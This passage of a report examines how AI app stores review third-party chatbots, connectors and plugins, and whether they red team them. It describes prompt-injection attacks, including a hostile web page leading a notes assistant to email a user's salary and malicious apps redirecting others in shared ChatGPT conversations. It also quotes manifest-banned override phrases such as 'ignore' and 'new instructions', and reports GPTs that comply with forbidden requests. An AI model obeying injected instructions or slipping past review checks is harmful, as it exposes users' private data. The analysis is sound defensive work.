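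The tool did not check for trademark abuse or misleading information, which Young and colleagues thought too difficult to judge without people. It could not open skills that required a linked account, including many smart-home skills, and developers could evade its keyword checks by rewording a reply. Human testers can handle linked accounts and reworded replies, but the hand test had covered only 755 skills, all from one category. Neither method could track what happened to a child's name after it reached the developer's server.

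Young and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Google immediately removed 43 actions. Amazon thanked them for drawing its attention to potential problems.

### What became of the two platforms

Cheng and colleagues recommended better training for reviewers, automated conversation tests and a new review after every change. Seymour and colleagues pointed out that a platform can't order a new review of a change it can't detect, so they suggested running voice apps on the platform's own machines. They also suggested that developers supply a map of each app's possible conversations so that testers could cover all of them. Developers can draw such a map for a scripted app, but not for one that generates its replies with a language model.

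Google removed all third-party conversational apps from Google Assistant on 13 June 2023, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. It began retiring the assistant itself on Android phones in September 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*. Gemini, the company's newer assistant, will fully replace Google Assistant on home speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

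Alexa skills lasted longer, and doubts about them continued. *Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills* describes a later automated study that used a language model to look for advertising in 45,477 skills. It found advertisements or promotional content in 13.58% of the skills and classed about 29% of the advertisements as possible policy violations.

Amazon announced developer tools for Alexa+, its new generative AI assistant, in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), and promised that customers who stayed with the original Alexa would keep their existing skills. Outside companies can now connect their services to Alexa+ as add-ons, including through MCP servers they have already built for other assistants, according to Amazon's developer documentation. These add-ons have their own certification guidelines.

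## OpenAI's GPT Store: review across millions of chatbots

Unlike most voice apps, the chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store followed no script, and there were far more of them to review. OpenAI had used red teaming on an earlier kind of third-party app, but it tested the system that all the apps shared rather than the individual apps.

### Plugins, tested as a system

In March 2023 OpenAI released plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Instacart, built the first ones. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that its staff and outside collaborators had carried out red-teaming exercises. The testers found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information that users sent them. OpenAI used the findings to restrict risky behaviour,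 show users when a plugin was running, and justify a gradual release. It did not say that anyone had red teamed each plugin separately.

The Financial Times (2023) interviewed members of the red team that OpenAI had hired to test GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, one expert cost roughly $1,000 to $4,000, which is little for testing a model that every plugin would rely on. Several testers worried about what would happen once plugins connected the model to outside sources.

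Testing the shared system did not show whether individual plugins were safe. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how users, plugins and the platform might attack one another, and identifies some OpenAI plugins that showed the potential for such attacks.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its review

OpenAI announced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened a store for them in January 2024. By then users had created more than three million, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. That count includes GPTs that users kept private, though Hou and colleagues cite it as the number of apps in the store. The number needing review was therefore smaller, but still very large. Hou and colleagues' own data set contains 663,119 GPTs.

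To list a GPT, a developer had to make it public and verify a name or website. OpenAI said its new review system included "both human and automated review" and that users could report GPTs. OpenAI did not say what the human reviewers did, how many GPTs they looked at, or whether they tried to make one misbehave.

According to OpenAI's help article *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools look for problematic content in GPTs, and OpenAI can stop a GPT from being distributed or, in rare cases, ban its developer. The article mentions human work on GPTs only for user reports, which a trained team handles together with automated systems.

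According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, a developer whose GPT has been restricted can either edit it and try to share it again or appeal the decision. Developers who appeal cannot edit the GPT until OpenAI decides or they withdraw the appeal, so a developer who thinks the decision was partly right cannot fix the GPT while disputing the rest. The article gives no time limit for a decision. It also doesn't explain what happens after a denied appeal, because its paragraph on denials is a copy of the one on approvals.

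OpenAI's checks also do not extend beyond its own platform. Many GPTs send data to outside services through links called actions, and OpenAI tells users in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that it does not audit or control how those services use or store the data.

### The claim that stores red team their apps

Hou and colleagues write that app stores enforce their policies through automated and manual review, using techniques that include red teaming. If that were right, the GPT Store would be a very large example of red teaming applied to third-party apps.

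Their source is OpenAI's announcement of its Red Teaming Network, which launched on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). Custom GPTs did not yet exist. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in fields from chemistry to law to help test its own models and products. It offered to pay them, often required confidentiality, and expected as little as five to ten hours a year from some members. The announcement did not mention apps made by outside developers.

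The source therefore doesn't support the claim. OpenAI may still have red teamed some GPTs, but it doesn't mention doing so in the store's launch announcement or in its help articles on moderation and appeals.

Hou and colleagues also tested the platform's checks with a single GPT. It looked like a task manager, but its files contained a list of phishing websites, and the platform let them make it public. They deleted it as soon as the experiment ended. The result suggests that the initial checks missed the files, but one brief test can't show what a human reviewer would have found later.

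### Scanning the instructions of 57,317 apps

The same team collected data on 786,036 apps from six stores over five months. They report that 15,996 apps "generated harmful content", but they counted these by scanning the instructions developers had written, not by judging the apps' answers.

Hou and colleagues could obtain instructions for only 57,317 apps, about 7% of the total. OpenAI's store did not publish them, so the team had to reverse engineer them from GPTs, which was slow because OpenAI limited the number of interactions. A small language model scored each set of instructions for 14 kinds of content, such as violence and hate. A second program searched for words from a dictionary of 31,783 terms in eight languages and flagged any text that contained at least two. The model flagged 23,505 apps and the dictionary search flagged 23,985. The team counted an app as harmful only if both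 methods flagged it, which gave a total of 15,996.

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with instructions | Share of those flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.3% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | Not scanned |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

*Results from Hou and colleagues.*

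FlowGPT accounts for 13,562 of the flagged apps, or 85%. It allows adult content if the developer labels it, so many of those apps may have been within its rules. The figure for Character.AI is probably too high because the researchers found its apps by searching for words linked to harmful content.

The dictionary was also imprecise. Its most frequent matches included "love", "power" and "fight", and a developer who tells a chatbot to avoid violent or explicit material has to use some of the same words as one who asks for it. Requiring both programs to agree should have removed some of these false positives, though it is unclear how many.

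The team also drew two other counts from documents. In 15,146 apps, the public description did not match the instructions well. The most common reasons were mismatched details and missing information, which may just be careless writing. Another 1,366 apps collected sensitive data in ways that contradicted their privacy policies. Neither check requires a conversation with the app, and a store could repeat both with little effort on every update.

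The researchers also tested how some apps behaved. They selected apps with keywords related to five malicious activities, such as phishing and writing malicious software, from the 31,494 that at least one program had flagged. They then made plain requests for help with those activities, asking up to three times if an app refused. They found 616 apps that could help effectively, including 198 that produced malicious software. This is closer to red teaming than the scans are, but Hou and colleagues do not report making the same requests to the underlying models, so it is hard to say whether the 616 apps were more dangerous than the models their users could already reach.

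During the five months, 5,462 apps disappeared from the stores. Hou and colleagues thought 132 of them were probably removed for policy violations, about one for every 6,000 apps collected. That rate is far below any of their estimates of the share of apps that are harmful, but it is weak evidence about review before listing, because apps that stores block at submission never appear in such data.

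Manual inspection finds far fewer violations. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs and found eight (0.8%) offering services that violated OpenAI's policies, including one for gambling on slot machines. This figure mainly reflects what the GPTs were built to do, and asking GPTs to break the rules produces very different results.

### Asking GPTs to break the rules

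In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process, from finding GPTs to judging their answers. They chose three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty, and compromising other people's privacy.

Their software first searched the store for words connected with each rule, such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". It found 821 GPTs and collected their titles and descriptions in less than 25 minutes.

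Next, OpenAI's model GPT-4o read each title and description and wrote ten test prompts to suit that GPT. Five were direct requests for something forbidden, and the other five hid the request in a story or role-play.

The software then sent the prompts to the GPTs through ChatGPT's website and saved the replies. OpenAI offered no programming interface for GPTs, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that automating the website broke its terms of service. This problem would affect other outside researchers but not a store operator.

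Finally, GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge. Each of OpenAI's rules is only a sentence long, so the researchers expanded each one into a list of forbidden and permitted behaviour. The judge compared every answer with the list, and a GPT failed if any of its answers broke the rule.

To check the judge against human labels, three of the researchers independently labelled 30 prompts and answers. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.826 for direct requests but only 0.126 for disguised ones. If three researchers with the same written guidelines can't agree whether a fictional phishing scene breaks a rule, a store's reviewers would probably disagree too, and so would the developers who receive their decisions.

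The researchers therefore used only direct requests from then on. One of them labelled 40 new examples, and the judge achieved an F1 score of 0.975 against those labels. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged answers that are violations, with recall (*R*), the share of real violations that the judge flags. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so the score is high only if both are high. Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the results for violations and harmless answers, weighted by the number of each.

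The score is uncertain because it is based on only 40 examples. The judge's accuracy was also 0.975, which means that it disagreed with the human once, but a true error rate as high as 13% would still be plausible. Small errors also add up, because one flagged answer is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 40, a GPT that gave five harmless answers would fail about 12% of the time. The judge probably raised false alarms less often than that for the cybersecurity GPTs, since only 7.4% of them failed for any reason.

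After dropping GPTs with missing descriptions or technical errors, the researchers had complete results for 782. Of these, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one answer that the judge classed as a violation. The rates differed enormously by category:

- 98.0% of romantic GPTs failed.
- About two-thirds of academic GPTs failed.
- 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs failed.

The overall figure depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search found, so it can't be applied to the rest of the store. Popularity made almost no difference to how often GPTs violated policy. On this evidence, testing the most popular GPTs first would protect more people per test but would not find many more violations.

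### How much one violating answer proves

The large test used direct requests for the forbidden thing, as an ordinary user might make, with no role-play or other disguises. This answers part of the objection that a single bad answer under adversarial prompting doesn't make an app harmful, since almost any chatbot will break a rule if someone pushes it hard enough.

The rest of the objection is stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether a GPT could produce prohibited content, not how often it did. Under their rule, a single violation fails a GPT, so a longer test makes failure more likely. A GPT that produced prohibited content in 1% of its answers would fail a five-prompt test about 5% of the time and a 100-prompt test about 63% of the time. The rule also treats all violations as equal, so writing an essay for a student counts as much as helping someone spy on another person.

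The study's expanded rule on romantic GPTs may also be stricter than OpenAI's own. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, whereas the researchers counted any romantic role-play as a violation. A GPT that normally gives dating advice but plays a boyfriend when asked would fail their test, though it might not break OpenAI's rule. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the final interpretation is OpenAI's.

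They also argue that the true rate of violations may be higher than 58.7%, because long conversations and cleverer requests could expose GPTs that passed. That is reasonable for the share of GPTs that *can* break a rule. But the study did not measure how many do harm in normal use, so 58.7% can't be taken as a minimum for that share.

The individual cases are probably the most useful results. Some GPTs presented themselves as romantic partners and advertised similar chatbots on other websites, which looks deliberate. One of the most popular GPTs in the sample was meant only to search and summarise documents, but it wrote a full university essay on request. A cybersecurity GPT helped to build monitoring tools when the user mentioned network administration, refused when the user said the target had not consented, and helped again when the user didn't mention consent. A human tester would want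 to follow up on that last case, since the GPT's safety seemed to depend on whether the user disclosed the lack of consent.

### Violations that come from the model

The essay-writing GPT raises the question of whether its developer had done anything wrong. ChatGPT will also write an essay if asked. To find out how often this explained a failure, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same prompts to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o without any customization. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of prompts. The results for GPT-4 were as follows:

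| | GPT-4 failed | GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT failed** | 348 | 34 |
| **Custom GPT passed** | 14 | 292 |

*Results from Rodriguez and colleagues.*

Custom GPTs and plain GPT-4 gave the same result on 93% of the sets. Of the 382 sets that a custom GPT failed, plain GPT-4 also failed 348, or 91%. The figures for GPT-4o were almost identical. Customization seems to have increased failures slightly, since the custom GPT alone failed 34 sets and the plain model alone failed 14, though some of those differences must be due to chance.

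A tester who puts generic forbidden requests to hundreds of GPTs is mostly testing one model hundreds of times. Removing a GPT achieves little if its users can get the same output from ChatGPT, and developers have limited power to fix behaviour that comes from the underlying model. It makes more sense to test the model thoroughly once for such violations, then repair it or add a filter that covers every app. OpenAI's red teaming before it launched plugins in 2023 followed much the same logic.

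An operator could then use the model as a baseline. In this study, running the prompts on plain GPT-4 would have set aside 348 failures as problems with the model and left 34 for a human to examine. But the comparison would probably set aside many GPTs built as a girlfriend or boyfriend, because plain GPT-4 would often play a romantic partner too. Those GPTs break OpenAI's rule because of their purpose, regardless of how the plain model behaves. A reviewer could find many of them by searching the store for "girlfriend", as the researchers did.

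The finding also covers only one kind of failure, forbidden text in reply to a direct request. The plain model has no private files to leak and no third-party service collecting data. Hou and colleagues compared the data that GPTs' actions collected with the relevant privacy policies and found that 29% of the actions collected sensitive data that the policies did not cover. An earlier study by Yu and colleagues, which Rodriguez and colleagues call the closest to their own, tested more than 200 GPTs with adversarial prompts and found them susceptible to prompt injection. Flaws like these depend on what the developer added, so an operator has to look for them in each app. Paying human red teamers is most likely to be worthwhile for this work.

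OpenAI could have afforded to run the simpler tests. Writing the prompts and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that having a person look at a single GPT for five minutes would cost about $1.25 in wages, and red teaming takes far longer than five minutes.

### What happened to the reported GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, the company expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT through its public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. Two weeks after that, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store, including ones that offered sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated romantic partners, or helped with cheating or criminal hacking. OpenAI may have removed them because of the email or for other reasons. Its reporting system was designed for a user with one complaint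 and had no obvious way to accept a tester's results for hundreds of apps.

The GPTs in the study no longer behave as they did then, because OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs altogether. The retirement date of 11 December 2026 is firm only for some accounts. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* states that the retirement affects all ChatGPT plans, but that its detailed dates apply to Enterprise customers, the large organisations that use ChatGPT under contract. Everyone else has to follow the notice on their own account. As of early November, OpenAI had set a later date of 11 February 2027 for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and for customers with an approved extension. Personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, though their existing ones still worked.

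When a GPT stops working depends on where its developer made it. A public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace will stop working on that workspace's date, even for someone using it from a free account. Developers can convert their GPTs to the new kind of plugin, which has its own directory and review process, but OpenAI warns that people who could use a public GPT may not have access to its replacement.

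## The ChatGPT and Claude directories in 2026

OpenAI's plugin directory has far fewer apps to review than the GPT Store, which it is replacing. It began as a directory of apps for ChatGPT and opened to outside developers on 17 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 122 apps that month and 888 by 4 May 2026, including 32 older ones from OpenAI.

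At that size, cost alone no longer rules out human red teaming. If each test took twelve hours, as it did for the invented notes assistant, testing the other 856 apps once would take about 10,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. Keeping up with new apps would be harder. The directory gained 369 in March 2026, enough to occupy about 27 testers for the month.

Anthropic runs a similar directory for Claude. To compare the two review processes, suppose the developer of the notes assistant runs the notes service, offers it through an MCP server and submits it to both companies.

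### Through OpenAI's review

OpenAI first verifies the person or business behind the plugin and rejects anything published under an unverified name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The developer then uploads the plugin, and automated checks look for problems in its listing and any skills it contains. Every skill must pass safety and security scans, which OpenAI says can take up to two hours.

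Next, the developer proves control of the server's web domain by placing a code there, and OpenAI scans the server for tools. The scan records each tool's name, description, accepted inputs and annotations. Annotations are labels that show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can do something irreversible. The notes assistant would have to mark its "send" tool as potentially destructive, because nobody can take back a sent email. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid developers from using descriptions to seek secrets, conceal behaviour or steer the model away from rival plugins.

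The guidelines also ban catch-all tools that could perform operations the developer has not listed separately for review. Anthropic similarly rejects any tool that can both fetch and change data. These rules make testing easier because a reviewer can see at once that the notes assistant can send email and decide to test that ability.

Some automated findings block a submission, but the developer can send others to OpenAI's review team. The team receives a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin in use and the developer's eight test cases, including three in which the plugin should not act.

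It is less clear what the team does with them. OpenAI states that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews" to understand how a plugin works and whether it conflicts with policy. OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection gives a better idea:

- Reviewers can't connect to the server or log in.
- A test case produces the wrong result.
- A tool returns personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention.
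- A tool's annotations don't match its behaviour.

The first two are functional failures. The data check goes further and can catch a careless developer whose server returns internal account numbers or passwords along with the notes. But OpenAI tells developers they can find this problem by running a few realistic requests and listing every user-related field in the replies. A reviewer could do the same without attacking anything.

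Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI can read an entire skill, but reading instructions doesn't fully reveal how a model will act on them.

### Why the negative cases are not red teaming

OpenAI gives developers a sample submission for a notes plugin much like the invented assistant. Besides the request to transfer $100, its negative cases include a user asking the plugin to delete all their notes and to show notes from a workspace they can't access. The workspace request is the closest to a security test, because a plugin that complied would expose someone else's data, but it is a single plain request worded by the developer.

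After the first refusal, a red teamer would try again with a different pretext. They would also look for problems the developer had not considered. None of the sample cases involves text written by a stranger, even though such text caused the invented assistant's most serious failure.

The developer also sets up the test account. In the invented example, the tester found that failure by planting a salary and a hostile web page among the notes, but OpenAI's reviewers start with the developer's sample data, which is unlikely to include anything hostile. A dishonest developer also knows which account the reviewers will use.

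The cases still have some value because they show whether a plugin recognises obvious limits, and the developer writes them, which saves reviewers work. With a working test account, reviewers could easily go beyond the eight cases, but OpenAI doesn't state whether they do.

Even a thorough test of a single plugin would miss some problems. Several apps can be active in one ChatGPT conversation, and they share its text. Wang and colleagues found that a malicious app could use this shared text to change what another app did, such as by making a harmless hotel-booking app search in the wrong city. They demonstrated such attacks on six ChatGPT models. They also found that some apps compose messages to the model while running, often from content on the developer's server, so a reviewer can't predict those messages by reading the app's code.

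Testing apps in combination might expose such attacks, but 888 apps make almost 394,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the attacks to the lack of separation between apps in the shared conversation, which only OpenAI can fix. Red teaming the platform with a few hostile test apps would therefore be a much better use of people's time than testing every pair.

### Through Anthropic's review

In July 2025, developers who wanted a connector listed filled in a form, and Anthropic contacted them if the connector seemed a good fit. Anthropic now lists connectors by default.

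Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a server to the Claude directory, but on team and enterprise plans only an account owner can do so. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not require proof that the developer owns the server's domain. The developer connects the server, describes the company, answers questions about data handling and confirms that they have run every tool. Anthropic also requires seven policy acknowledgements, including one on prompt injection. A dishonest developer can tick all seven, and Amazon's experience with Alexa suggests that such declarations achieve little unless someone checks them.

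Anthropic then scans the submission automatically for policy compliance and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". Its rules forbid tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, direct Claude to use software the user didn't request, or interfere with other tools. Software can check many of these rules easily because they concern text.

Another rule requires each description to match what the tool does, and checking that requires using the tool. Anthropic asks for a test account only if a connector advances to a closer review, so it is unclear how much the first scan can reveal about tools that need a login.

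The review of a Community connector can end there. A person also reviews some submissions, and Anthropic may escalate connectors "flagged as highly useful to Claude users" to review for the "Verified" label. Software selects these connectors, and developers can't apply. Reviewers then run a functional test of each tool. For the notes assistant, they would check that it can find a note, open it, draft an email and send it, and that it gives a helpful error message when something goes wrong. An assistant could pass this test and still email the user's salary to a stranger after reading a hostile web page.

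Anthropic acknowledges this limit by telling users that verification isn't a security audit. An earlier version of its *Connector verification* defined a Verified connector as one that Anthropic had reviewed "for quality and security". The current wording is "quality and compatibility", together with compliance with the directory policy at the time of review. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and it may have reduced the review or only described the same review more accurately.

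### Directing reviewers by usefulness or by risk

There is a good case for sending reviewers to the most useful connectors. More people benefit from each test, and the Verified label mainly means that a connector works, which matters most for connectors users want. Many other connectors may not last long enough to justify a review. When Liu and colleagues followed a set of remote MCP servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

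Usefulness is a poor guide to security, however. The expected harm from an app is roughly the number of users, multiplied by the chance that a serious flaw affects each of them and by the harm it would do. Usefulness mainly affects the number of users and probably has little bearing on the chance of a flaw, since popularity made almost no difference to how often apps broke the rules in the study of 782 custom GPTs.

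Suppose a recipe connector has 100,000 users and the notes assistant has 5,000, and a flaw is equally likely to affect any user of either app. If leaking someone's private notes is more than twenty times as bad as giving them a faulty recipe, red teamers should test the notes assistant first.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measures usefulness, but if the measure depends on how many people use a connector, those people will have used it before a reviewer does. A malicious developer who wants data from one company may never need many users.

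An operator could instead assign red teamers by risk, starting with information it already collects, such as tool annotations, requested permissions and answers about data handling. The notes assistant would rank high because it reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages. Developers supply much of this information and can understate the risk, so the operator would have to spot-check some apps that appear harmless.

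Both companies already consider risk to some extent when they review apps. Anthropic requires Verified review before it publishes connectors that use a different server address for each customer, and it lets only Verified connectors embed websites. OpenAI may also give additional review to plugins that embed web pages. Both companies ban apps that transfer money, so they don't have to test some of the riskiest software, but neither ban would cover the notes assistant.

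Usefulness and risk call for different tests, so Anthropic could continue to run functional tests on useful connectors while a small red team attacked connectors with dangerous combinations of permissions, even if few people used them.

### What neither company discloses

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its directory documentation that people adversarially test every app. Neither discloses there how many reviewers it has, how many hours they spend on an app or what share of submissions they reject. OpenAI declines to estimate how long a review takes, and Anthropic tells developers only that review times vary with the length of the queue. Listing in Anthropic's directory is free, so developers' fees don't pay for testing.

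Such testing may still happen. Anthropic states that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews" of listed software and reserves the right to test it for security vulnerabilities. Either company could also have its model red teamers attack a listed app without announcing it. But neither company has promised such tests, so users can't rely on them, and outsiders have no way to judge how strict the reviews are.

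A rejection rate alone wouldn't show how well reviewers catch dangerous plugins. OpenAI's common reasons for rejection include a test account whose password has expired, so a high rate could mean that reviewers are catching them or that developers are making clerical mistakes in their submissions. A store would have to publish the reasons for rejection too.

### Changes after approval

Once the notes assistant is live, OpenAI scans the assistant's server every day and compares its tools with the approved versions. Deleted tools disappear after the next scan. New tools and changes to a tool's description or inputs must pass automated checks, but they don't need human approval. Until they pass, new tools stay unavailable and ChatGPT keeps using the old definitions of changed tools.

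If the developer appeals, people on the review team consider the held changes, and automatic updates pause until the team decides or the developer withdraws. Appeals are a sensible way to correct false positives, but they direct human effort to changes that software has already flagged. Nobody appeals when a scan misses something harmful, so other checks have to find those cases.

The daily scan covers a tool's definition. OpenAI tells developers that it retains "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". A developer can change the code behind a tool without a new scan or submission if the published definition still holds. For example, a server could start keeping a copy of every email it sends while the tool's name, description and inputs stay the same. A tester who repeated the original requests might see no difference.

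OpenAI is stricter about the server's address. A developer who wants to change hosts has to submit a new plugin, which prevents the silent host changes that Kraishan found in the open MCP registry.

Anthropic gives connector developers more freedom. They can add, change or remove a tool by deploying the change to their server, without resubmitting. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that sentence, and the directory policy promises ongoing reviews but gives no schedule. Anthropic may now rescan connectors regularly, but it doesn't document how often or what would happen to a changed tool before the next scan.

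Anthropic has a reviewer approve changes to the description, categories or icon in a connector's public listing. The developer of the notes assistant would need a person's approval for a new icon but would not have to resubmit the assistant to add a tool that deletes notes.

Anthropic also collects daily figures on each connector's use and performance, including the number of accounts using it, its error rate and its response times. These figures should reveal when a connector has stopped working, so they can help show when a functional test is out of date. A connector that leaks data without producing errors would still look normal in these figures.

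The rules for Anthropic's plugins are much tighter, because the company can read their files. Each plugin comes from a GitHub repository, and Anthropic validates each new version it picks up and scans it for security problems. A version may pass, fail or be held for a reviewer to read. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes, though Anthropic can allow later versions of a plugin to go live automatically. If a new version fails the security scan, later ones wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

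Anthropic pins each plugin in its public marketplace to a specific version that has passed safety scanning, so new users install that version even if the developer has since changed the files. OpenAI requires a new package and a new review for changes to skills, and the approved package stays in use in the meantime.

| What the developer changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A connector's tool description or inputs | Old definition stays until the new one passes automated checks | Developer deploys the change without resubmitting |
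| Code behind a connector's tool | Takes effect at once if the definition still holds | Developer deploys the change without resubmitting |
| A skill inside a plugin | New package and new review | New scan; by default a reviewer publishes each version |
| A connector's public description | New package and new review | A reviewer approves the edit |

*Rules in the two companies' developer documentation.*

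Pinning protects only what is in the package. If a pinned plugin relies on a remote MCP server, the developer can still change the server. For the notes assistant, the operator could pin the instructions that tell the model when to send an email, but not the code that sends it.

### How much retesting would cost

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, gives some idea of how often listings change. Bharti's software saved copies of the public MCP registry up to six times a day and followed 19,099 servers over 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some way. If OpenAI's 888 apps changed at that rate, about 13 would change each day. Repeating a twelve-hour red team test for each would take about 157 hours of work a day, enough for 20 full-time testers. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take a little over three hours.

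This is only a rough guide, because a curated directory may change faster or slower than an open registry, and because Bharti measured registry entries, including descriptions of up to 100 characters, rather than the live tools.

About three-quarters of servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Watching only the most active servers would still miss most description changes. When Bharti ranked servers by past changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next. Most servers had no earlier description change to rank, and new servers had no history.

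Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and periodically checking the whole registry. OpenAI's daily scan does much the same for tool definitions. An operator could also have people briefly review each change that gives a tool new powers, such as sending messages, and save full red team tests for the few changes that seem dangerous. To catch apps whose behaviour changes while their definitions stay the same, the operator would also have to retest some apps at random.

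### What users learn about the review

Anthropic shows users how deeply it has reviewed a connector. Verified connectors have a checkmark, and Community connectors have a separate label. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. Anthropic's documentation also advises users to connect only to developers they trust, check the permissions they grant and watch for unexpected changes in a tool's behaviour. Few users are likely to watch for such changes consistently, especially when the changes happen on someone else's server.

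A checkmark can still mislead people who don't read the explanation. In the voice assistant survey, large majorities trusted Amazon and Google to detect inappropriate apps, although the reviews let many through. A user could easily take "Verified" to mean safe, when Anthropic means that the tools worked and the connector met its policy on the day of the review. The label also doesn't affect access. Once a user connects it, a Community connector's tools get the same access as a Verified connector's.

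When OpenAI opened app submissions in December 2025, it promised that users connecting an app would see its privacy policy and the types of data it might receive. OpenAI's developer documentation describes no labels for different depths of review, so someone choosing a plugin can't tell whether reviewers only ran the developer's eight test cases or went further.

The companies also differ in how they promote apps that have had little review. OpenAI shows most plugins in its directory only to people who search for them or follow a direct link, and reserves prominent placement and proactive suggestions for a small number that users find valuable. Anthropic makes every connector in its directory eligible for suggestions during a conversation, so Claude could recommend the notes assistant to someone who had never heard of it, before anyone at Anthropic had tried to send an email with it.

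## Microsoft and Salesforce: validation and paid security audits

When a business installs an app for its staff, one flaw can expose the entire company's email or customer records. Stores that sell to businesses therefore have more reason to pay for deep testing than the ChatGPT and Claude directories do. Microsoft offers developers an optional audit that includes a penetration test. Salesforce requires a security review and charges sellers of paid apps for it.

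### Microsoft's automated checks

Microsoft's store lists agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and the company's other office programs. The simplest kind, a declarative agent, resembles a custom chatbot. The developer includes instructions in the agent's manifest, the set of files that describes the agent to Copilot.

When a developer publishes an agent or loads it for testing, Microsoft checks the manifest against its responsible-AI rules. An agent fails if it appears to encourage harmful acts, provoke arguments, bypass the model's guidelines or violate copyright. Microsoft's example is CityRanker, a travel assistant with instructions to promote cities known for extremist groups and suggest that users join those groups. If an agent fails, its developer can edit it and try again. Microsoft doesn't say what performs the check, but it is almost certainly software,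 because further checks run whenever the agent processes a user's prompt.

CityRanker is an easy case because the harm is explicit in its instructions. A dishonest developer would probably write blander instructions. The checks on users' prompts could catch more, since they examine the agent in use and continue after it is listed.

Developers can also build a custom engine agent, which gives them full control over its behaviour. Microsoft describes this as the only option for uses that conflict with its standard responsible-AI guidelines. Microsoft may therefore have the least control over the agents that most need testing.

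### Validation against store policy

Microsoft also validates each submission against its marketplace policies. The policies still carry the date August 2024, although they cover newer products (Microsoft, 2024). Policy 1140.9, on Copilot agents, states that "Agents must comply with Responsible AI checks" but doesn't specify whether people or machines carry them out.

Most of the policy concerns whether the agent works. The agent must respond within nine seconds, run in six Microsoft programs and have at least three screenshots in its listing. It must also ask the user's permission before it calls an outside server. To stop developers from manipulating Copilot, the policy bans hidden characters and phrases such as "ignore" and "new instructions" from the manifest. Software could easily enforce this rule, but the list also includes "delete", so a simple word search would flag a legitimate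 notes app that offers to delete notes.

An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Validation guidelines for Copilot agents* comes closest to describing an adversarial test. It requires an agent to reject misuse and inappropriate language and to offer the user a way forward. Microsoft doesn't specify how thoroughly to test this, so a tester could send one rude message or spend an hour trying to persuade the agent. The guidelines also advise against supporting highly consequential tasks such as bulk deletion, but they mark this as "good-to-fix", while a missing Copilot screenshot is "must fix".

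Policy 1010.3 covers agents in Microsoft's Security Store, which help security staff with jobs such as sorting alerts. These agents must "pass tests for RAI" (responsible AI). This wording is stricter than that of the store's certification guide, which requires only that agents comply with responsible-AI standards. Neither document describes the tests, gives a pass mark or identifies who runs them. Microsoft is more specific about rejecting agents that merely run a fixed prompt, but that rule concerns usefulness more than safety.

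### Microsoft 365 Certification

Every agent's developer must also complete Publisher Attestation, a questionnaire about security and data handling that Microsoft says usually takes an hour or less. Developers who want a stronger badge can apply for Microsoft 365 Certification, in which human analysts audit the app and the company behind it.

The developer has 14 days to describe the system and another 60 to supply evidence of its security controls, with a possible extension of up to 60 days. Analysts read the evidence and check by hand whether the app requests more permissions than it needs. Most apps that rely on outside servers must also pass an annual penetration test by an independent company.

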